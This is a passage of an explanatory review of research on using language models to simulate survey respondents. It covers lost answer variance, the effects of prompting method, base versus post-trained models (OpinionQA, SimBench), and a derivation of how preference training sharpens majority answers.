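The term $\text{Var}(\text{E}[Y \mid x])$ measures how much average answers differ between kinds of people, and $\text{E}[\text{Var}(Y \mid x)]$ measures disagreement among people who fit the same description. A model that gives one fixed answer per persona loses all of this disagreement. In Gong and colleagues' test, all 20 simulated individuals in a group had the same description, so any variety in their answers had to come from the model's randomness.

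Other prediction methods can also understate how much survey answers vary. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, a 2026 study of individual survey answers, compared language models with a random forest, a standard statistical method that combines many decision trees. The language models kept between 67 and 85 percent of the real variance, and the random forest kept 72 percent. Answers to partisan questions kept nearly all their variance, while answers about personal judgements lost much of it. Some of the narrowing comes from the task, because the best single guess about a person is usually close to what similar people say, whichever method is used.

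In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, seven questions about ethical norms and one about immigration each got the same answer from every simulated person. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) compared groups of independent simulated people with direct estimates by the same model. In 85 percent of cases, the share of simulated people giving the most common answer was more than 15 percentage points above the direct estimate for that answer. The effect was strongest where one answer seemed the sensible one and weakest where the scenario involved a trade-off, but it was also common for matters of taste, such as food. The paper compared two outputs of the same model, so this result doesn't show which method was closer to real people.

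### Asking the model to reason first

*An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering. GPT-4o-mini, Llama 4 and Qwen3 simulated 100 participants in the World Values Survey on 16 questions about gender, politics and religion. The chain-of-thought answers clustered heavily on particular options, most of all with Llama 4, even though writing out the reasoning might be expected to help by making the model consider how a person's traits point to different answers.

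One of the simulated people was a man born in the 1970s with a middle level of education. The real man agreed that a university education matters more for a boy than for a girl. The model's written reasoning attributed a single view to him, that he valued education equally for both sexes "despite past societal norms favoring boys", and the model strongly disagreed on that basis.

However, reasoning did not cause the clustering. Yu and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy or diversity between chain-of-thought prompting and asking for an immediate answer. The one-sentence justifications in Gong and colleagues' test are therefore unlikely to be the main reason their simulated individuals agreed so often.

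Yu and colleagues then tried to make the answers more varied with a method called ClaimSim. For each trait of the person, the model wrote five claims about the question and summarized where they agreed and conflicted. It then answered the question with those summaries in its prompt. The answers became more diverse but not reliably more accurate. Of the three methods, ClaimSim came closest to the real distribution in five of the nine combinations of model and subject, and was the worst in the other four. For half of the questions, the claims supported the same side whatever the person's traits, so they gave the model little disagreement to draw on.

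Other evidence suggests that reasoning can make simulations less accurate. *Beyond Averages* (2026) tested models against a private 2010 experiment in which Koreans chose instant noodles under 12 promotions. Across model families and sizes, asking for explicit reasoning made the distribution of simulated choices match the human distribution less closely. The models reproduced fairly well which promotions people preferred, but missed the variation in how many packets people bought.

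Gong and colleagues ran their prompts for direct percentage estimates with and without a request for a justification. The request slightly reduced both the excess spread and the overall error. A plausible explanation for the difference from simulated individuals is that reasoning about one person ends in a single answer, while reasoning about a group can end in a set of percentages.

### Smaller and larger models under two prompts

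Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, varied both the prompt and the size of the model. They tested a smaller and a larger model from Anthropic (Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) and from Meta (Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B). They used 10 questions from the General Social Survey of Americans and 16 questions, covering 63 countries, from the World Values Survey.

Chen and colleagues used two prompts that described the same person. One asked the model to predict that person's answer, and the other asked for the probability of each possible answer. The second prompt combines simulation with direct estimation, since the model states percentages for one individual at a time. Chen and colleagues then pooled the results and compared them with the real distribution.

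The distance measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is based on KL divergence and compares each distribution with the average of the two. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap.

| Survey and prompt | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Llama 8B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American survey, single answer | 0.090 | 0.082 | 0.056 | 0.072 |
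| American survey, probabilities | 0.011 | 0.017 | 0.023 | 0.016 |
| World survey, single answer | 0.382 | 0.274 | 0.232 | 0.293 |
| World survey, probabilities | 0.046 | 0.037 | 0.130 | 0.046 |

Every model came closer to the real distribution when it gave probabilities than when it gave single answers. The effect of size depended on the model family and the prompt. With single answers, the larger Claude model was closer than the smaller one on both surveys, while the larger Llama model was farther on both. With probabilities, the larger Llama model was closer on both surveys, and the larger Claude model was closer on one and farther on the other.

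Some of these comparisons are weak because the smaller models often failed to give usable probabilities. On the American survey, 57 percent of Llama 8B's replies were invalid. On the world survey, 85 percent of Llama 8B's replies and 40 percent of Haiku's were invalid. The Claude models didn't have this problem on the American survey, where their order changed with the prompt. Sonnet was slightly closer when asked for single answers, and Haiku when asked for probabilities.

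These distances don't show which model lost more spread, because a prediction can be far from the survey for other reasons, such as favouring the wrong answer. Chen and colleagues did not report standard deviations, but they sent the two Claude models the same single-answer prompts from the American survey twice at temperature 1, which gives some idea of the spread. The answer changed 2.6 percent of the time for Haiku and 1.1 percent for Sonnet.

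Two random people from a group split 60/40 would disagree 48 percent of the time, since $2 \times 0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.48$. The Claude models changed their answers about as rarely as if every persona had a 99-to-1 preference. For a given persona, the larger model was somewhat more repetitive, even though its pooled answers were closer to the real distribution. Both models had lost almost all the variety within a persona, so greater size could not make the loss much worse.

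How closely the answers followed people's traits provides further indirect evidence. Chen and colleagues calculated the share of variation in the models' answers explained by differences between groups, then subtracted the share found among real people. With single answers on the world survey, the typical excess rose from 0.087 for Haiku to 0.107 for Sonnet, and from 0.030 for Llama 8B to 0.136 for Llama 70B. Either less disagreement within groups or wider gaps between them would produce this pattern, so the figures don't show whether the larger models lost more spread.

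The single-answer prompt asked the model to predict how "this specific person" would answer, and the best prediction for one person is the most likely answer. Even a model that followed this instruction perfectly would produce too uniform a population. Gong and colleagues asked for a person selected at random, so uniform answers were more clearly a failure in their test.

### Comparing versions with only one method

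Changing the method can reverse the ranking of two model versions. Meister and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, and Anthropic's Haiku (smaller) and Opus (larger) models of the time on the same questions. The table gives the average total variation distance from the real answers, so lower is better.

| Way of asking | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Haiku | Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated percentages | 0.291 | 0.229 | 0.254 | 0.226 |
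| Thirty answers in one reply | 0.318 | 0.278 | 0.309 | 0.325 |
| Next-token probabilities | 0.455 | 0.550 | – | – |
| Next-token probabilities, rescaled | 0.296 | 0.273 | – | – |

GPT-4 was more accurate than GPT-3.5 when it stated percentages, but less accurate when the researchers read its next-token probabilities. Researchers using only the probabilities would have concluded that GPT-4 understood public opinion less well. Rescaling the probabilities put GPT-4 ahead again. Since rescaling can't change which option has the highest probability, most of GPT-4's extra error must have come from probabilities that were too concentrated.

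The ranking of Opus and Haiku also reversed. Opus was better at stating percentages, but Haiku was closer to the survey when each model wrote out thirty answers. Opus's error was 44 percent higher with the thirty answers than with stated percentages, while GPT-3.5's was only 9 percent higher. A model can improve at estimating opinion without improving equally at producing a realistic set of answers.

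Suppose a group is split 60/40 and an older model estimates the split at 75/25. When it simulates individuals, it answers at random in those proportions, so its sample is about 75/25. A newer model correctly estimates 60/40 but always gives the likeliest answer when it simulates individuals, so its sample is 100/0. The newer model would look much more extreme in the simulated samples, overestimating the majority by 40 points instead of 15, but its direct estimate would have no error. Both results would be correct, but only the direct estimates would measure the accuracy of the models' information about the group.

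Comparisons based only on role-played answers can therefore miss differences between models. The nine models whose role-played answers about climate change were always highly concerned might have given quite different estimates of how many people feel that way.

Direct estimates alone can't show whether a model will produce a realistic set of individuals, which matters to researchers who want to ask simulated people follow-up questions or show them a message and see how they respond. Simulating individuals also still reduces accuracy more for some models than for others. Bang and colleagues found that using sixteen personas instead of a direct estimate reduced accuracy only slightly for Claude Fable 5.2 but more clearly for GPT-6.1 Sol.

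To compare versions fairly, researchers need to ask each model the same questions in both ways, with the same personas, temperature and instructions about reasoning. Repeating some persona prompts would also show how often each model changes its answer. Researchers also need to record the exact version and date, because a provider can change a model without changing its name. The political scientists who had tested ChatGPT in April 2023 repeated a prompt in July, after OpenAI had updated GPT-3.5 Turbo, and found that the coldest ratings had become warmer and the warmest somewhat cooler.

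## Models before and after post-training

A base model and its post-trained version have the same size and pretraining, so comparing them avoids most of the differences between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If researchers ask both versions a question in the same way, any change in the answers comes from post-training. Researchers often can't do this because base models don't reliably follow requests for percentages, which complicates some of the best-known results.

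### OpinionQA

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) ran an early comparison of this kind in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* They took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew polls held between 2017 and 2021, and worked out how the American public and 60 groups within it, such as Democrats, widowed people and those over 65, had answered. They used this dataset, OpinionQA, to test nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. Four were base models, and the other five had further training meant to bring them closer to what people want, which the paper calls human feedback.

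The models got each question without a persona, and the team used the next-token probabilities of the answer letters. To compare these with the survey they used the Wasserstein distance $W$, the average number of steps that answers would have to move along the scale, as in Gong and colleagues' test. If everyone in a survey answers "a great deal", a model that answers "a fair amount" is one step away, and a model that answers "not at all" is three steps away. Total variation distance would treat those two errors as equal. For a question with $N$ options, the score is

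$$1 - \frac{W(p,q)}{N-1},$$

and a model's representativeness is its average score over all the questions. A perfect match scores 1.

All 60 groups were closer to the general public than any of the models was. Most models matched the public about as well as Democrats and Republicans match each other on climate change. The feedback-trained models generally did worse than the base models. Davinci, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 base model, scored 0.79 for similarity to self-described moderates, while its successors text-davinci-001, 002 and 003 scored 0.72, 0.76 and 0.71. AI21's post-trained model scored 0.80, almost the same as its base version's 0.81.

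text-davinci-003, a close relative of the GPT-3.5 behind the first ChatGPT, gave the most concentrated answers. It typically gave one option a probability above 0.99, and its answers implied that more than 99 percent of people approved of Joe Biden. Santurkar and colleagues tested whether the model favoured unpopular answers or exaggerated the support for popular ones. They compared its answers with each political group's real answers, sharpened with a temperature of 0.001, which puts practically everyone behind the group's most common answer. On contentious topics, text-davinci-003 came close to the sharpened versions of liberal and moderate opinion, so it often favoured those groups' most common answer but left out the people who disagreed.

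"Human feedback" covers different kinds of training here. OpenAI trained text-davinci-001 and 002 by supervised learning on human-written replies, and used reinforcement learning only for text-davinci-003. It also built 002 and 003 from a different base model, code-davinci-002, which the study did not include. The cleanest before-and-after comparison among the OpenAI models is therefore between davinci, which scored 0.79, and text-davinci-001, which scored 0.72 without any reinforcement learning.

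*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) repeated the comparison with base and post-trained versions of GPT-3, Gemma and several Llama models on two sets of questions. The base models were closer to the human answers on both sets and had higher entropy. The post-trained models mostly put their probability on one or two options.

### Why a flat guess can score well

Neither result shows that the base models contained more information about public opinion, because a model that uses no information about a question can outscore one that correctly identifies the most popular answer. For example, if 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of people choose the four ordered options on a question, a model that gives every option 25 percent scores 0.83 on OpinionQA's measure, while a model that gives the most popular answer every time scores 0.67.

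*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) examined OpinionQA's way of asking, using questions from the US Census Bureau's main demographic survey. The order of the options strongly affected the models' answers. After correcting for that, the models' answers had high entropy on every question, whereas the entropy of people's answers varied a lot between questions. Models of all sizes agreed best with whichever groups had evenly divided opinions. Something like this seems to have happened in OpinionQA, where the model with the highest score for moderates, 0.82, was the smallest tested, a 350-million-parameter version of GPT-3 called ada.

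Direct estimates can benefit in the same way. In *Speak vs. Know* (2026), the post-trained model OLMo-3.1-32B stated answer percentages for the World Values Survey without reference to any country. Among 66 countries and regions, Mongolia's real answers were the second closest to the model's estimates. This is probably because Mongolians' answers are spread almost evenly over the options, so any fairly even estimate is close to them.

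OpinionQA also measured the models' default answers. Its prompts didn't ask the models to predict other people's answers, so the results can't show how accurate their direct estimates of public opinion would have been.

### SimBench

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, asked models to predict how groups would answer instead, and gave no credit for guessing that every answer is equally common. Their benchmark, SimBench, combines 20 datasets with participants from more than 130 countries. Some are opinion surveys such as Afrobarometer and the European Social Survey. Others contain moral dilemmas, choices between gambles, personality tests, ratings of jokes and general knowledge questions. One part has 7,167 test cases about a dataset's whole population, and the other has 6,343 about narrower groups, such as people aged 30 to 49.

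The score compares the total variation distance of the model's prediction $q$ with that of a uniform prediction $u$, which gives all the options equal shares:

$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{\text{TV}(p,q)}{\text{TV}(p,u)}\right).$$

A perfect prediction scores 100 and equal shares score 0. On the invented survey with a 60/30/10 split, the prediction of 75/20/5 scores 44, the nearly flat 35/33/32 scores 6, and a prediction that everyone chooses A scores −50. (In the benchmark itself, the denominator is the average for the whole dataset, because a question with perfectly even human answers would otherwise mean dividing by zero.)

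Hu and colleagues tested 45 models with between half a billion and 405 billion parameters, none newer than 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest, at 40.8, followed by GPT-4.1 at 34.6. The best base model, OLMo-2-32B, scored 15.9, and ten models scored below zero. The results include 13 pairs of a base model and its final post-trained version.

| Model | Base | Post-trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
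| Qwen2.5 3B | 8.84 | −12.04 | −20.88 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.75 | 6.36 | −2.39 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 11.92 | 20.75 | +8.83 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 12.27 | 23.76 | +11.49 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.34 | 27.61 | +14.27 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.12 | −0.15 | −4.27 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.21 | 16.56 | +15.35 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.65 | −1.91 | −1.26 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 7.66 | 18.62 | +10.96 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.53 | 18.33 | +12.80 |
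| OLMo 2 7B | 2.56 | −21.36 | −23.92 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 13.83 | 9.59 | −4.24 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 15.90 | 18.32 | +2.42 |

Post-training raised the score of every model with 14 billion parameters or more. Among the smaller models, it raised only Gemma 3 12B's score and sharply lowered two others. A study that used only small open models could easily conclude that post-training makes predictions of public opinion much worse, while one that used only large models could conclude that it improves them.

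More capable models tended to make better predictions. Across eight models for which Hu and colleagues could find other test results, SimBench scores correlated at 0.94 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult exam covering many academic subjects. The correlation was 0.71 with Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the reply they prefer, and only 0.48 with competition mathematics. Eight models is a small sample, but it shows no sign that more capable models are worse at predicting people.

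### Questions on which people agree or disagree

The averages in the table don't show an important difference between questions. Hu and colleagues sorted the questions by the normalized entropy of the human answers, the entropy divided by its maximum for that number of options. It runs from 0, when everyone agrees, to 1, when all the answers are equally popular. They calculated how much post-training changed the score at each level of disagreement.

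On the questions with the most agreement, the post-trained models scored up to 40 points higher than their base versions. This advantage shrank as disagreement grew, with a correlation of −0.94, and reached zero at a normalized entropy of about 0.8. Above that level, the base models predicted better. Hu and colleagues call this the alignment-simulation tradeoff.

The crossover at a normalized entropy of 0.8 corresponds to a split of about 76 to 24 on a question with two options. A 90/10 split has a normalized entropy of 0.47, and a 60/40 split has 0.97. The invented 60/30/10 survey has 0.82, very close to the crossover. On many contested political questions, neither side has three quarters of the public, so these questions fall in the range where base models did better on average.

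The correlation of −0.94 describes averages over groups of questions, so the pattern is less regular for any single question. In Hu and colleagues' regression on about 208,000 individual predictions, the total variation distance fell by 0.25 for base models as normalized entropy went from 0 to 1, and rose by 0.10 for post-trained models. But the whole regression, including the differences between models and datasets, explained only 17 percent of the variation in the errors.

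Part of the pattern follows from arithmetic. A prediction of 50/50 misses a 90/10 split by 0.40 but a 55/45 split by only 0.05, so a model that always predicts equal shares gets more accurate as people disagree more. A model that always predicts 90/10 gets less accurate. The base models' scores in the table are mostly between 0 and 16, so their predictions were only slightly better than equal shares overall. Much of their advantage on divided questions may therefore come from predicting nearly equal shares, rather than from information about how opinion divides.

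Hu and colleagues also got predictions from the two kinds of model in different ways, using next-token probabilities for the base models and direct estimates for the post-trained ones. They had good reason to, because every post-trained model they tested did much worse with next-token probabilities than with direct estimates, and many scored far below zero. But since the method changed along with the training, the comparison shows how well each kind of model can do with a suitable method and doesn't isolate the effect of post-training. If they had used next-token probabilities for both, post-training would have looked much more harmful.

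### The gain and the loss from instruction tuning

Hu and colleagues used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the effect came from narrower answers. This statistical method splits the effect of one thing on another into a part that passes through an intermediate quantity and a part that doesn't. Here the intermediate quantity is the normalized entropy of the model's prediction.

The analysis uses two regressions, both of which control for the dataset, the model family and how much people disagreed. The first estimates that instruction tuning lowers the entropy of a prediction by 0.11. The second estimates how the score depends on both entropy and instruction tuning. At the same level of entropy, tuned models scored 6.46 points higher than base models. With tuning held constant, an increase in entropy from 0 to 1 was associated with a score 15.60 points higher.

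Multiplying the fall in entropy by its effect on the score gives the cost of narrower answers:

$$-0.11 \times 15.60 \approx -1.7.$$

With unrounded figures it is −1.74, so the total effect of instruction tuning is

$$6.46 - 1.74 = +4.72 \text{ points}.$$

On these estimates, narrowing cancelled about a quarter of what the models gained in other ways. Hu and colleagues attribute the gain of 6.46 points to better instruction following and reasoning about the group in the prompt, but the analysis measures neither. The 6.46 points are the difference that remains between tuned and base models after adjusting for entropy, so they must include any benefit of switching from next-token probabilities to direct estimates.

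The size of the net gain is also uncertain. The regressions don't control for model size, and the table shows that whether tuning helps depends on it. The plain average of the 13 changes in the table is +1.5 points, well below 4.72. The loss of 1.74 points is based on a single estimate of how entropy affects the score, but extra entropy helps on divided questions and hurts where people agree, so a benchmark with more divided questions would probably produce a larger loss.

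Further training doesn't have to narrow a model's predictions. Centaur is a version of Llama 3.1 70B that its developers trained on the choices of participants in psychology experiments. Like a base model, it did best where people disagreed, while Meta's general-purpose instruct version did best where they agreed. Centaur scored 8.54 on SimBench, compared with 1.21 for the base model and 16.56 for the instruct version. Among the 8-billion-parameter models, the one trained on experiments scored 14.50, compared with −0.15 for the instruct version.

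### Consensus and accuracy in health attitudes

In *Implicit bias in digital health*, Gao, Feng and Jahng (2025) found the same link between consensus and accuracy in newer models, but they had no base models for comparison. They put 42 questions from the World Values Survey to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen 3, in English and in Chinese. Some questions were about health policy, and others covered subjects such as family and trust that the team considers relevant to health. Each model answered each question 100 times, again without a persona.

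Gao and colleagues measured consensus as the standard deviation of the shares that the options received, which is zero when all options are equally popular. They measured accuracy as one minus the Jensen–Shannon distance, the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For GPT-5 in English, accuracy was on average 0.46 standard deviations higher when consensus was one standard deviation higher (95 percent confidence interval 0.26 to 0.66). This standardized regression coefficient was positive for all four models in both languages, and ranged from 0.25 for Gemini in Chinese to 0.46 for GPT-5 in English.

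Gao and colleagues suggest that a widely shared opinion leaves a clearer signal in the training text, but their data also fit a simpler explanation, that models give the same answer most of the time. On average, a model's favourite option took over 80 percent of its answers, and changing the temperature made little difference. When asked in Chinese whether government should put higher health spending ahead of lower taxes, Qwen 3 chose higher spending all 100 times. In the survey, 60 percent of Chinese respondents and 49 percent of Americans preferred higher spending. A model that always gives the popular answer matches the survey best on questions where nearly everyone agrees, so it would show a positive coefficient even if it had equally good information about every question. Direct estimates on the same 42 questions could distinguish the two explanations, but the study did not include any.

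A side experiment suggests that GPT-5 had better information than its default answers revealed. When the prompt described a Lebanese woman over 50, its match with that group rose from 0.32 to 0.66. It is unclear which version of GPT-5 gave these answers, because the paper lists May 2024 as the access date for the models, more than a year before OpenAI released GPT-5.

### Ten answers from Qwen3-14B

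*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) compared Qwen3-14B, an instruct model, with its base version. Each model answered 200 questions ten times at temperature 1. For each question, Liu grouped answers whose wording overlapped enough and counted the groups. The ten answers formed 9.26 groups on average for the base model and 3.58 for the instruct model. All ten fell into one group on 1 percent of the questions for the base model and 28.5 percent for the instruct model.

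The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. One asks what happens if you eat watermelon seeds. The seeds pass harmlessly through the body, and a good model should give that answer every time, so fewer distinct answers can be an improvement. But a sample of simulated people should not all answer alike when asked whether taxes are too high. Liu's result shows that post-training can greatly reduce the variety of a model's replies, but it doesn't measure any loss of accuracy about public opinion, because no survey was involved.

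The size of the drop also depends on the length of the replies, since longer replies have more room to differ in wording. Liu's standard limit was 40 tokens, about 27 words. In a test with 50 of the questions, the Qwen instruct model gave 3.02 distinct answers at that limit and 8.30 when it could write 200 tokens. Even at 200 tokens, it gave ten matching answers to 8 percent of the questions, while the base model did so for practically none. The Qwen pair is the most extreme example in Liu's paper and isn't typical. Other instruct models kept far more variety at the standard limit, with 7.27 distinct answers for Llama 3.2 3B and 7.87 for Mistral 7B.

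### Which stage of post-training narrows the answers

Some developers publish the model after each stage of training, so researchers can check which stages make answers less varied. Liu used two such series. In Zephyr, built on Mistral 7B, the average number of distinct answers fell from 9.28 in the base model to 8.63 after instruction tuning and 8.01 after direct preference optimization. Liu attributes the loss of variety to preference training, because the share of questions with ten matching answers rose most at that stage, from 1.5 to 4 percent. But the two stages lowered the average number of distinct answers by about the same amount. In Tulu 3, built on Llama 3.1 8B, the average fell from 9.46 to 9.02 after instruction tuning, then rose to 9.31 after preference training and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

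*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) found a similar sequence in survey answers, using the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 and the World Values Survey. The base model's answers varied more than people's, with a standard deviation 1.22 times as large. Instruction tuning cut this ratio by 0.63, to about 0.6, and preference training added back 0.05. As variety fell, the share of respondents whose answer the model matched rose by only 0.9 percentage points from 50.3 percent. Despite its excess variety, the base model's overall distribution was closer to the survey's than that of any other model tested.

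Further training on the survey itself raised the match with individuals to 57.9 percent and left the answers with half the spread of human answers. Giving everyone the most common answer to each question matches 52.6 percent of respondents, about the same as GPT-4o. As with the climate surveys, a model can match more individuals by moving its answers towards the majority's.

Jang and colleagues, who tested repeated answers rather than direct estimates, report a more uniform pattern. In every model family they could compare, the instruct version was worse than its base model at giving answers in the right proportions. The gap grew with each stage of post-training and was larger where tuning had changed the model's parameters more.

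Preference training sometimes improved direct estimates. SimBench includes the intermediate versions of OLMo 2. The 13-billion-parameter model's score fell from 13.83 to −20.54 after instruction tuning, then recovered to 9.42 after direct preference optimization. The 32-billion-parameter model's score fell from 15.90 to 11.28, then rose to 19.80. Both stages lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's score, from 2.56 to −11.36 and then to −19.62. Part of the drop after instruction tuning may again come from the change of method, since only the base versions answered through next-token probabilities. The change after preference optimization is easier to interpret because the versions before and after it both gave direct estimates.

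Safety training may also narrow models' answers, because it teaches them to avoid certain replies. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* tested models after abliteration, an edit to a finished model that removes its tendency to refuse requests. The edit raised the variance of the answers from 85 to 90 percent of the human level in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, but lowered it from 67 to 45 percent in Gemma 3. If safety training were the main cause of narrow answers, removing its effects should have raised the variance in both models, though the edit doesn't restore the base model and may disturb other abilities.

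In all these experiments, instruction tuning reduces the variety of a model's answers. The effect of preference training differs between experiments and seems to depend on the model, the training data and how researchers ask the questions. Rewarding preferred replies can push a model towards a single answer, but why this happens is a separate, mathematical question.

### What this says about GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

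None of these studies includes the base versions of both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Write $B$ for the error a base model would make on some question and $P$ for the change that post-training makes to it. Then the difference between the two finished models is

$$(B_{4} - B_{3.5}) + (P_{4} - P_{3.5}).$$

Researchers can observe only the combined effect of the base model and post-training. Suppose GPT-3.5 overestimates a majority by 5 points and GPT-4 by 15. GPT-4's base model might have been more extreme, with post-training having the same effect on both models. Or the base models might have been equally extreme, with post-training narrowing GPT-4's answers more. GPT-4's base model could even have been less extreme, if post-training narrowed its answers much more.

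However, GPT-4's direct estimates were more accurate than GPT-3.5's in the tests by Meister and colleagues. On questions about opinions and favourite books, people who guessed the answers of the same American groups were off by a total variation distance of 0.250, between GPT-4 (0.204) and GPT-3.5 (0.259). Both models had been through post-training, so having it can't alone explain the improvement. GPT-4 may have started from a better base model, had more suitable post-training, or benefited more from the same kind of post-training, as the larger models in SimBench did.

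The studies of open models make it plausible that post-training narrowed the answers of both GPT models, and text-davinci-003 is direct evidence of extreme concentration in an early relative of GPT-3.5. This evidence can't show that post-training narrowed GPT-4's answers more than GPT-3.5's. The SimBench crossover also doesn't settle what to expect on a particular question. About 73 percent of Americans think global warming is happening, and counting everyone else as a single second answer gives a normalized entropy of 0.84. That is so close to the crossover that base and post-trained models would be about equally accurate on average.

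## Why preference training can favour the majority answer, and what corrects it

Even when only a small majority of raters prefers an answer, the model that scores best in preference training gives that answer almost every time. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) proved this from the training objective in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*.

### From a 60 percent majority to a 98 percent answer

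Suppose that a share $p$ of raters prefers answer A to answer B. The reward model gives each answer a score, and the usual version assumes that the gap between the scores, $d$, determines how often raters choose A:

$$P(\text{A preferred}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}.$$

Developers choose the scores that make the raters' actual choices most likely. The best fit sets this probability equal to $p$, which gives a gap of

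$$d = \log\frac{p}{1-p},$$

using natural logarithms. For $p = 0.6$ the gap is about 0.41. The reward model has lost nothing at this point, since anyone could recover the 60/40 split from the gap.

The split disappears in the next step, reinforcement learning. Developers look for the model with the highest average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is the KL divergence between the two models multiplied by a number $\beta$. If the starting model answers A with probability $s$ and the new one with probability $x$, the quantity to maximize is

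$$x\,d - \beta\left[x\log\frac{x}{s} + (1-x)\log\frac{1-x}{1-s}\right].$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $x$ to zero gives

$$\log\frac{x}{1-x} = \log\frac{s}{1-s} + \frac{d}{\beta},$$

and substituting the reward gap for $d$ gives the odds of answer A:

$$\frac{x}{1-x} = \frac{s}{1-s}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Direct preference optimization has the same best solution.

With $p = 0.6$, the raters' odds of preferring A are 1.5. If the starting model is evenly split, it ends up answering A 60 percent of the time at $\beta = 1$. At $\beta = 0.5$ the model's odds of answering A are $1.5^2 = 2.25$, so it answers A 69 percent of the time. At $\beta = 0.1$ the odds are $1.5^{10} \approx 58$, so it answers A 98 percent of the time. The table shows how often the best-scoring model would answer A for different majorities, also starting from an even split.

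| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

According to Slocum and colleagues, developers usually set $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1. If the model initially gives each answer equal probability, training produces the raters' split rescaled with a temperature of $\beta$, so values this low greatly increase the majority answer's share.

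The result also depends on the starting model. If the model answers A only 10 percent of the time, training on a 60 percent majority of raters who prefer A raises that to 87 percent at $\beta = 0.1$. If it already answers A 60 percent of the time, the same majority raises that to 69 percent even at $\beta = 1$, because the formula multiplies the model's odds of answering A by the raters' odds of preferring it.

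With more than two answers, the best-scoring model gives each answer a probability proportional to the share of raters who like it best, raised to the power $1/\beta$. If raters split 60/30/10, as in the invented survey, the model would answer 78/20/2 at $\beta = 0.5$ and would choose A 99.9 percent of the time at $\beta = 0.1$. This result holds only if a single score per answer can describe all the raters' choices.

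### The penalty and the reward

Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to the KL penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues instead that the loss comes from maximizing the average reward, and that the penalty only counteracts it. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) also found that variety keeps falling without the penalty, and that the penalty preserves some of it by keeping the model close to the base model.

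The formula supports this second explanation. As $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, the probability of A rises towards 100 percent. Without any penalty, the highest average reward comes from always giving the higher-scoring answer, however small its lead.

The penalty has a drawback: the KL divergence combines the variety of the model's answers with their closeness to the starting model's answers, so $\beta$ controls both. A developer who raises $\beta$ to keep more variety also prevents the model from learning much from the raters. If the starting model answers A 10 percent of the time and 60 percent of raters prefer A, training with $\beta = 1$ raises A to only 14 percent.

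### Limits of the result

The formula describes the best possible score, which real training may not reach. Zephyr's developers used $\beta = 0.01$, which would turn almost any majority into near certainty. Yet in Liu's test, Zephyr gave about eight distinct answers in ten tries, only slightly fewer than before preference training. Its training probably stopped far short of the best possible score, at least on those questions.

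The derivation also doesn't apply to instruction tuning, which has no reward to maximize, so it can't explain the narrowing at that stage. In several of the experiments on open models, that narrowing was larger than the narrowing from preference training.

Another limit is that $p$ is the share of raters who prefer a reply, which can differ from the share of the public who hold the opinion it expresses. A rater who opposes a tax may still prefer a clear argument for it to a muddled one against it, and raters are not a representative sample of the public. Preference training could therefore amplify an answer that most of the public rejects.

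Sometimes the sharpening is useful. Suppose all raters would prefer A on reflection, but 40 percent of their choices are careless mistakes, so the data split 60/40. A model that answers A 98 percent of the time is then closer to what the raters want than one that copies the split. In the preference data that Slocum and colleagues used for their chat experiments, raters disagreed 37 percent of the time, and researchers attribute much of this to random error. The training method can't distinguish a careless choice from a real difference of opinion.

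The most important limit for survey research is that the formula describes how often a model gives each answer, and a direct estimate of public opinion is a single answer. Suppose raters compare two estimates of public support for a tax, 60 percent and 90 percent, and 70 percent of them prefer 60, the correct one. At $\beta = 0.1$, a model that was evenly split before training would give the correct estimate more than 99.9 percent of the time afterwards. Training has made the model's choice between the estimates extreme, but its estimate is still 60 percent. If 70 percent of raters had preferred the higher figure, the model would almost always have given 90 percent. A sharpened model can therefore make accurate direct estimates, but the formula does not guarantee them.

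### Calibration before and after post-training

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70 percent of the answers it gives with 70 percent confidence are correct. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared the base and post-trained versions of GPT-4 on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The base model's next-token probabilities were highly calibrated, and post-training made their calibration significantly worse. The two versions did equally well on average on the multiple-choice exam questions OpenAI tested, so lost knowledge is unlikely to explain this.

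This is direct evidence of what post-training did to GPT-4, but the report has no such comparison for GPT-3.5. It is only indirect evidence about surveys, because an exam question has one correct answer and a calibrated model can be 99 percent sure of it. When the public is divided, a prediction that 99 percent of people will give the same answer is wrong.

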